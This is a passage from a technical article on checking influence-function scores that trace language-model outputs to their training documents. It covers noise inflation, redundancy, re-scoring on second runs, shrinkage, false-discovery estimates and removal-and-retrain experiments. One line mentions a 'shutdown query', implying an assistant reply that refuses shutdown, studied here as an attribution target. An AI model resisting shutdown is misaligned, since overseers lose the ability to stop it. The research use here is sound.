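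The model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported well enough. After the removal, a newly trained model still got about 400 of them right and missed the other 261. Guessing can't explain the correct answers, because a fact counted as learned only if the model picked the right answer from a long list in three differently worded questions. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can also infer some answers from related facts or from a person's name.

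The new model also got about 160 facts right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, the model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model on each version of the data, with different data orders, so chance could have changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Some of the 261 lost facts may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences.

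The grammar experiment shows similar redundancy. When Dai and colleagues removed 87% of the sentences that directly displayed one agreement pattern, accuracy fell only from 74% to 69%. Removing the same number of top-ranked sentences that did not display the pattern lowered accuracy to 64%.

Redundancy and concentration leave different traces as a researcher removes more documents. Suppose 1,000 interchangeable documents support an output, and its log-probability grows with the logarithm of their number. Removing $k$ of them lowers the log-probability by

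$$a \ln\frac{1000}{1000-k}$$

where $a$ sets the scale. Removing one document costs 0.001$a$, removing 100 costs 0.11$a$, and removing 900 costs 2.3$a$, about two and a half times what adding up the single effects would suggest. Each further removal costs more because fewer substitutes remain. If a few documents do most of the work, the first removals cost the most and later ones cost less.

The GPT-2 results look more like concentration than redundancy, since the first 50 passages had the largest effect. Results for the two grammar patterns tested with a second group size also suggest concentration. But redundancy could still exist below the level either experiment reached, and a group can contain both a few dominant documents and many interchangeable ones.

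### When removal changes nothing

If removing the top-ranked documents changes the model no more than removing random ones, the scores may be mostly error, or the documents may be redundant with others that remain. In the refusal experiments, redundancy should have made the effect grow as the researchers deleted more examples, but they found no steady trend even after deleting 5% of the data. This is only moderate evidence against redundancy, because thousands of near-substitutes might still have remained.

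Influence may also be spread too thinly for removing the top-ranked examples to have much effect. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's rate of declining unanswerable questions by 20 percentage points, and the top 2.5% of examples account for a tenth of that increase, four times their share of the data. Removing them would reduce the increase by 2 points, while removing a random 2.5% would reduce it by 0.5. The two results would differ by only 1.5 points, even though the ranking would be good and the scores could be exact.

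Random variation between training runs can easily hide a difference that small. If the share of declined questions had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, detecting a 1.5-point difference at two standard errors would take about 14 runs in each group. If each model were trained only once, a true drop of 2 points from the original model would appear as a rise about a quarter of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* gives an uncertainty range for the random sets but not for the ranked ones. All runs used the same data order, which should reduce the noise, but by an unknown amount.

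The cause may also lie outside the ranked data. After pretraining, a model may already tend to decline certain questions, and fine-tuning on almost any set of polite exchanges could bring that tendency out. Some fine-tuning examples would still have the highest scores, but removing them would barely change the model's behavior because the tendency came from pretraining.

Small, widely spread effects and too few runs seem to explain the refusal results at least as well as inflated scores do. They would produce weak results that sometimes go the wrong way, even if the ranking finds relevant examples. But the published results can't rule out inflation, because they don't compare the size of the predicted change with the size of the actual change.

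The disposition experiments also differed from the grammar experiments in ways that made a null result more likely. The grammar models learned everything from the ranked corpus and had gone through it at least 14 times when Dai and colleagues tested them. The four open models had learned most of their abilities from other data and went through the fine-tuning data once. Their scores also concerned the probability of particular refusal sentences, while the test counted refusals in any wording.

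### When removing a group works

Removing the top-ranked documents can change the model far more than removing random ones, even if most of the top-ranked documents have no influence. In the earlier example with 1,000 real documents among five million, removing the 500 highest-scoring documents would change the output by 597$s$, where $s$ is the noise in one score. A random 500 would usually contain no real documents, and removing them would change the output by about 0.3$s$ on average. The top-ranked group's effect would be about 2,000 times as large, even though 301 of its documents had no influence.

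A successful group removal therefore shows that at least some members have an effect, alone or together. It doesn't show which ones, so it doesn't justify treating each of the first few documents as a cause. None of the experiments in this section removed just one top-ranked document from a language model's training data.

The removed groups were also much broader than the tails that made influence look concentrated. The power laws describe the top one in 10,000 passages, while the smallest group removed here was 20,000 of 2.4 million sentences, or about one in 120. In that corpus, the top one in 10,000 would be 244 sentences. Removing the top 20,000 lowered accuracy on one pattern by 5.4 points, so if each of the 244 had ten times the average effect in that group, removing them would lower it by only about 0.7 points. Results for that pattern varied by about 0.6 points between the five models,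 even when the researchers removed 60,000 sentences.

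## How can a study tell real concentration from inflated scores?

The most direct checks are to rescore the top documents on a second model, or to remove them, retrain, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Other checks take less compute but detect fewer kinds of error. No published study appears to have measured the inflation of a large language model's top-ranked documents in any of these ways, though a few have carried out parts of these checks on smaller models.

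| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring on a second model | Run noise | Errors that both models share | One training run |
| Scoring unrelated queries | Errors that push a document up for every query | Errors specific to the real query | Little, because document gradients can be reused |
| Shrinkage and deconvolution | Errors included in the noise estimate | All other errors | At least one training run, to estimate the noise |
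| Estimating how many top entries are false | Errors as likely to lower a score as to raise it | Errors that mostly raise scores | None, or one training run |
| Removing groups and retraining | Every kind, but only as a net total | Which individual documents are wrong | Dozens of training runs for each query |

### Scoring the same documents on a second model

A researcher can rank documents by their scores from one training run, then train another model on the same data with a new random seed and use it to score the top documents again. Noise in the second run did not affect which documents were selected, so run noise does not inflate the new scores.

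In the earlier example, 1,000 documents have a true effect of 3$s$ and five million have none. The 500 highest scores average 4.21$s$. On a second run, the same 500 documents would average 1.19$s$, a ratio of 0.28, so their first scores were on average about 3.5 times too high. If the noise is independent across documents, the second average has an error of about 0.045$s$. One extra run therefore measures the group's inflation well, although each document's own second score is still as noisy as its first.

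The ratio is correct here only because all the noise changes between runs. Suppose instead that half of the noise variance comes from systematic error, which is the same in both runs. The 500 documents would then average 2.70$s$ on the second run, a ratio of 0.64. The researcher would conclude that the scores were about 1.6 times too high, when they were still 3.5 times too high.

Scores can also drop without any error, because a document may influence one model and not another. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic problems. They used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens over short stretches of training, then removed 1% of the blocks at a time and repeated the same stretch. For a model with 152 million parameters, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four such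 stretches. But between models with 86 million parameters trained from different seeds, the block rankings correlated at only 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

MAGIC's scores measure influence in one training run, so low agreement with scores from another run doesn't make them wrong. Re-scoring on another run therefore suits questions about what the data tends to produce, but a study that uses it to judge a single finished model could mistake real influence for noise.

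The kinds of text at the top were much more stable than the individual blocks. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as among all blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. The worked examples also shared the test's format, which probably explains part of the effect. If the top documents change between runs, researchers could still check whether the same kinds of document keep ranking at the top.

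*f-INE* reports the variation over three runs, which comes closest to this check for language models of several billion parameters. This variation doesn't show how far the top scores would fall on a run that wasn't used in the ranking.

### Unrelated queries and decoys

Documents with large gradients tend to score far from zero whatever the query, so a researcher can find them by scoring documents against queries unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a study scores five million documents for 100 such queries and keeps the top 500 for each. Each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a given list. If the lists were independent, only about one document would appear on three or more of them, and probably none would appear on four. Documents that appear more often than this must have some general property that raises their scores.

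One correction divides each document's score for the real query by the standard deviation of its scores for unrelated queries. This resembles dividing by the gradient norm, but also accounts for the gradient's direction. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to a method that trains many slightly altered copies of a model and measures how the losses on a document and a query vary together across those copies. The correlation of the two losses gave better results than their covariance, which is larger for documents whose losses vary a lot.

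A document that ranks highly for every query may still have real influence. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured influence by training a finished model further. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the same two training examples had the most influence on almost every test sentence. Unrelated queries can therefore show that a document's influence isn't specific to the behaviour, but confirming that the influence is real requires retraining.

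A study can also shuffle the words of the real output and score the result. If the scores fall as steeply down the ranking for the shuffled text as for the original, the steepness is poor evidence about the behaviour. The comparison should use the shape of the two rankings rather than the size of the scores, because a model usually assigns shuffled text a low probability. The shuffled query therefore tends to have a longer gradient, which multiplies every document's score by the same factor. Shuffled text isn't a perfect null either, since some documents really affect the probability of its words.

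Unrelated and shuffled queries will not reveal documents that rank highly only because they look like the real query. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. They knew which documents had taught each fact, so they could count how many of a fact's $N$ source documents appeared in the top $N$. EK-FAC found 70% of the source documents when each fact had one, and 45% when each fact had 50. They then added decoys that copied the format of the test questions but concerned other functions. The decoys lowered EK-FAC's results further and reduced TRAK's to almost zero.

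For the shutdown query, a decoy could be a reply that keeps the same style but has the assistant agree to be shut down. Documents that rank highly for both replies probably match the topic or the tone rather than the refusal.

### Is the largest influence unusual?

Even exact scores have a maximum, and it can be large in perfectly ordinary data. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, worked out how large it should be for linear regression, where they could calculate influence exactly. If $S$ is a set of observations, removing it changes the estimated coefficients by

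$$\Delta(S) = \left(X_{-S}^{\top} X_{-S}\right)^{-1} X_S^{\top} r_S$$

where $X_S$ holds the features of the set, $r_S$ holds its residuals in the full fit, and $X_{-S}$ holds the features of the remaining data. Because the inverse uses only the remaining data, the formula accounts for leverage and for overlap within the set, both of which influence functions miss. The most influential set of a given size is the one with the largest effect on the coefficient of interest.

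According to extreme-value theory, the maximum of many random values, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. Influence has no upper limit, so the Weibull family, which has one, doesn't apply. The other two are the Gumbel, whose tail falls exponentially, and the Fréchet, whose tail follows a power law.

Konrad and Kuschnig proved that the maximum influence of a set of fixed size follows a Fréchet distribution if the features or the residuals have a power-law tail. The heavier tail determines the exponent. If both tails are light, the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution. It also follows a Gumbel distribution when the set grows with the dataset, but more slowly, because summing many contributions evens out the extremes.

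Their test has three steps:

1. Choose the Gumbel or the Fréchet from the size of the set and the tails of the data.
2. Set the suspect observations aside, split the rest into blocks, find the largest influence in each block, and fit the chosen distribution to those maxima. With a Gumbel, add a correction because the maximum of the full dataset is usually larger than the maximum of one block.
3. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the one observed.

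They applied the test to a disputed finding in economics, that rugged terrain helps African economies although it hinders development elsewhere. Removing one country, the Seychelles, changes the estimate by 0.077. The fitted Gumbel has a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, so the probability of an influence that large is

$$p = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(0.077-0.020)/0.004}\right) \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

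The paper reports an even smaller value, below $10^{-16}$, which these rounded parameters don't reproduce. With either value, the influence of the Seychelles is far too large to be ordinary variation. The Seychelles and Lesotho together change the estimate by 0.046, which isn't unusual for a pair of countries ($p$ = 0.216).

A large influence can also pass the test. In a dataset on the incomes of 32,561 people, removing the most influential 1% could raise the coefficient for men from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and the test found neither change excessive. A result can therefore depend heavily on a few observations even when nothing is wrong with the data, especially in the Fréchet case.

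The test assumes the influences are exact, so it doesn't address noise in the estimates. If someone applied it to a language model's influence scores, the fitted tail would mix true effects with errors. One huge error would look like an excessively influential document, and if huge errors were common, they would look like ordinary variation. The theory also covers only linear regression and assumes features and residuals are independent. A rough equivalent for language models would be to collect the top score for each of many unrelated queries, adjust for the length of each query's gradient, and check whether the real query's top score is unusually high compared with them.

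### Correcting each score for its own noise

If some documents have noisier scores than others, each score needs its own correction. A researcher can adapt the reliability rule by replacing the common noise $s$ with each document's own noise $s_d$, then multiplying each score by $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s_d^2)$.

Suppose $\tau$ is 2. A document with a score of 10 and noise of 1 has an expected effect of 8, while one with a score of 12 and noise of 4 has an expected effect of 2.4. This correction reverses the order of the two documents, which shrinking every score by the same factor can't do.

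Two training runs are enough to estimate the run noise. Subtracting one of a document's scores from the other cancels its true average effect, so half the squared difference estimates the noise variance. Vary and colleagues use the same kind of paired difference for predictions about subsets of the data. For a single document, the estimate is nearly useless, and relying on it would favour documents whose two scores happened to agree. Averaging the estimates over, say, 1,000 documents of similar length and gradient norm works better, giving the variance to within about 4%. If true effects also grow with the gradient norm, a researcher should divide the scores by the norm before shrinking them and multiply by it afterwards. Otherwise the formula will shrink the scores of documents with large gradient norms too much.

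According to *Valuing Winners*, shrinkage can bias the estimate downwards when one option really is far better than the rest. This is a serious drawback for a study meant to detect a few documents with far more influence than the rest.

Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates the whole distribution of true effects, including how much of the total the largest ones account for, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The researcher lists many possible effect sizes, gives each a weight, and blurs the resulting distribution with the known noise, then adjusts the weights until the blurred distribution matches the observed scores. Tweedie's formula, by comparison, gives only the average true effect behind a score.

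This can reveal concentration that noise has hidden. In the five-million example, the top 500 scores make up only about 0.1% of the sum of all positive scores, because millions of documents with no effect contribute small positive amounts. But the true influence is split equally among 1,000 documents, so any 500 of them account for half of it.

Deconvolution is very sensitive to the noise estimate. If the true noise were 5% larger than estimated, about 600 documents with no effect would score above 3.85$s$, instead of about 300. The method would probably count the extra 300 as evidence of real effects.

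### How many entries in a top list are false?

Post-selection inference gives a confidence interval that remains valid after someone has picked the document for its high score. The simplest version makes the intervals wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all five million contain their documents' true effects. Each interval extends about 5.7$s$ on either side of the score, so a document that scored 6$s$ would have an interval from 0.3$s$ to 11.7$s$. In the running example, only about three of the 1,000 documents with a real effect would score high enough for their intervals to exclude zero.

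Conditional methods, which *Valuing Winners* reviews, instead adjust for the winner having had to beat its rivals. They work well when the winner is far ahead. If the top score is 6$s$ and the next is 4$s$, the corrected estimate is still almost 6$s$. But if the next score is 5.9$s$, the estimate falls to about −0.8$s$, because a much weaker document, on the rare occasions when it won, would score barely above the runner-up. The intervals can also become extremely wide, and a hybrid method limits their width by combining the two approaches.

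For a list of 500 documents, it may be more useful to estimate how many entries are false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind to decide which inputs matter to a model. If the scores of irrelevant items are as likely to be negative as positive, the number of scores below $-t$ shows roughly how many false ones lie above $t$:

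$$\text{estimated false share} = \frac{\text{number of scores} \le -t}{\text{number of scores} \ge t}$$

In the five-million example, about 301 scores fall below −3.85$s$ and 500 lie above 3.85$s$, so the method correctly estimates that 60% of those 500 are false. Raising the cut-off to 4.8$s$ would leave about 40 documents, about 10% of them false. The method doesn't require knowing the size of the noise, and it still works if long gradients make some documents much noisier than others.

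Documents can also have real negative influence. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, retraining confirmed the scores, yet the most helpful and most harmful blocks came from the same kinds of text in nearly the same proportions. Counting those harmful blocks as errors would greatly overstate the share of false scores.

A second training run solves this problem. Of the 500 top documents in the example, the 301 with no effect would each have an even chance of scoring negative on the second run, so about 150 would. Documents with a real effect would almost never score negative. About 30% of the 500 would therefore have negative second scores, and doubling that share again gives an estimate that 60% have no effect. A document with no effect but a large positive systematic error would usually score positive again, so this check would count it as real.

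### Comparing predicted and actual changes

A researcher can detect errors that recur in every run only by changing the training data and retraining. To measure inflation, a study could remove groups of documents from several levels of the ranking, such as ranks 1 to 50, 51 to 500 and 501 to 5,000. For each group, it would also remove a control group of the same size with similar lengths and gradient norms but scores near zero. The controls show how much removing that many similar documents changes the output, whatever their scores. The study would then compare each group's change beyond its control's with the change predicted by the sum of the group's scores. Across several groups, the slope of actual change against predicted change is 1 if the scores are the right size and below 1 if they are inflated.

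Comparing the slope at different levels would also help identify the type of error. In the five-million example, the ratio of actual to predicted change is 0.53 for the top ten documents, 0.28 for the top 500 and 0.08 for the top 5,000. The ratio would instead be lowest at the top if the errors had a heavier tail than the true effects, and about the same at every level if the gradient norm scaled effects and errors alike.

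Damping and leverage shrink scores, which can offset inflation, so a slope of 1 could mean that two errors have cancelled. Re-scoring the documents in a second run can separate run noise from other errors. In the version of the example where half the noise variance is systematic, the top 500 documents have a ratio of 0.28 when the prediction uses the original scores and 0.44 when it uses scores from a second run. Run noise therefore accounts for a factor of 0.64 (0.28/0.44), and systematic error accounts for the remaining factor of 0.44.

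Estimating the slope for a group of documents takes far fewer training runs than measuring a single document's effect. Suppose a group's scores predict that removing it will lower the output's log-probability by 2, and that this log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. With ten models trained without the group and ten trained without its control group, the ratio of the measured fall to the predicted fall would have a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a ratio of 0.28 from 1.

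*LoRIF* reports the closest experiment so far. For each of ten Wikipedia queries, the researchers removed the 128 highest-scoring passages from a training set of 232,585 and retrained GPT2-small with three seeds. The query's perplexity rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the top 1%, or 2,325 passages, raised it by 2.87, so the first 128 passages each had, on average, about 7.5 times the effect of the next 2,197. Removing passages also shortened training, but removing the 128 lowest-scoring ones shortened it equally and slightly lowered perplexity. This is good evidence that true effects rise steeply towards the top of a ranking, at least in a small model. But the study had no random control and didn't compare the size of the changes with the size of the scores. Its separate leave-one-out test reported only rank correlations, which ignore size.

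*Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) shows the value of a random control. It studied models that estimate age from medical data and measured the gap between their estimates for patients and healthy people, in standard deviations. Removing training subjects chosen by influence widened this gap more than random removal did, at every level of removal and with all ten seeds. For type 2 diabetes, the gap was 0.601 with the full data and 0.595 after removing a random half of the subjects, so having less data can't explain the improvement.

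Even if a ranking looks plausible, a study still has to check the scores by retraining. Lee and colleagues also ranked blocks by a plain product of gradients. For a test of arithmetic, the ranking seemed sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only between −0.08 and 0.21.

The main obstacle is that each query has its own top documents, so testing their removal requires retraining models separately for each query. Quirke and colleagues removed random subsets, so they could use the same 400 retrained models to test 50 queries. LoRIF's experiment removed the top-ranked and bottom-ranked groups of documents at four sizes for two methods, which required 480 retrained models for only ten queries.

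Restarting from a saved checkpoint and repeating a short stretch of training would take much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it tests influence only over that stretch. When Lee and colleagues scored blocks over the whole training run of their smaller model, many scores became too large for the computer to represent. After they limited how much values could grow during the calculation, the scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with the retraining results, which they couldn't distinguish from chance with only 12 subsets.
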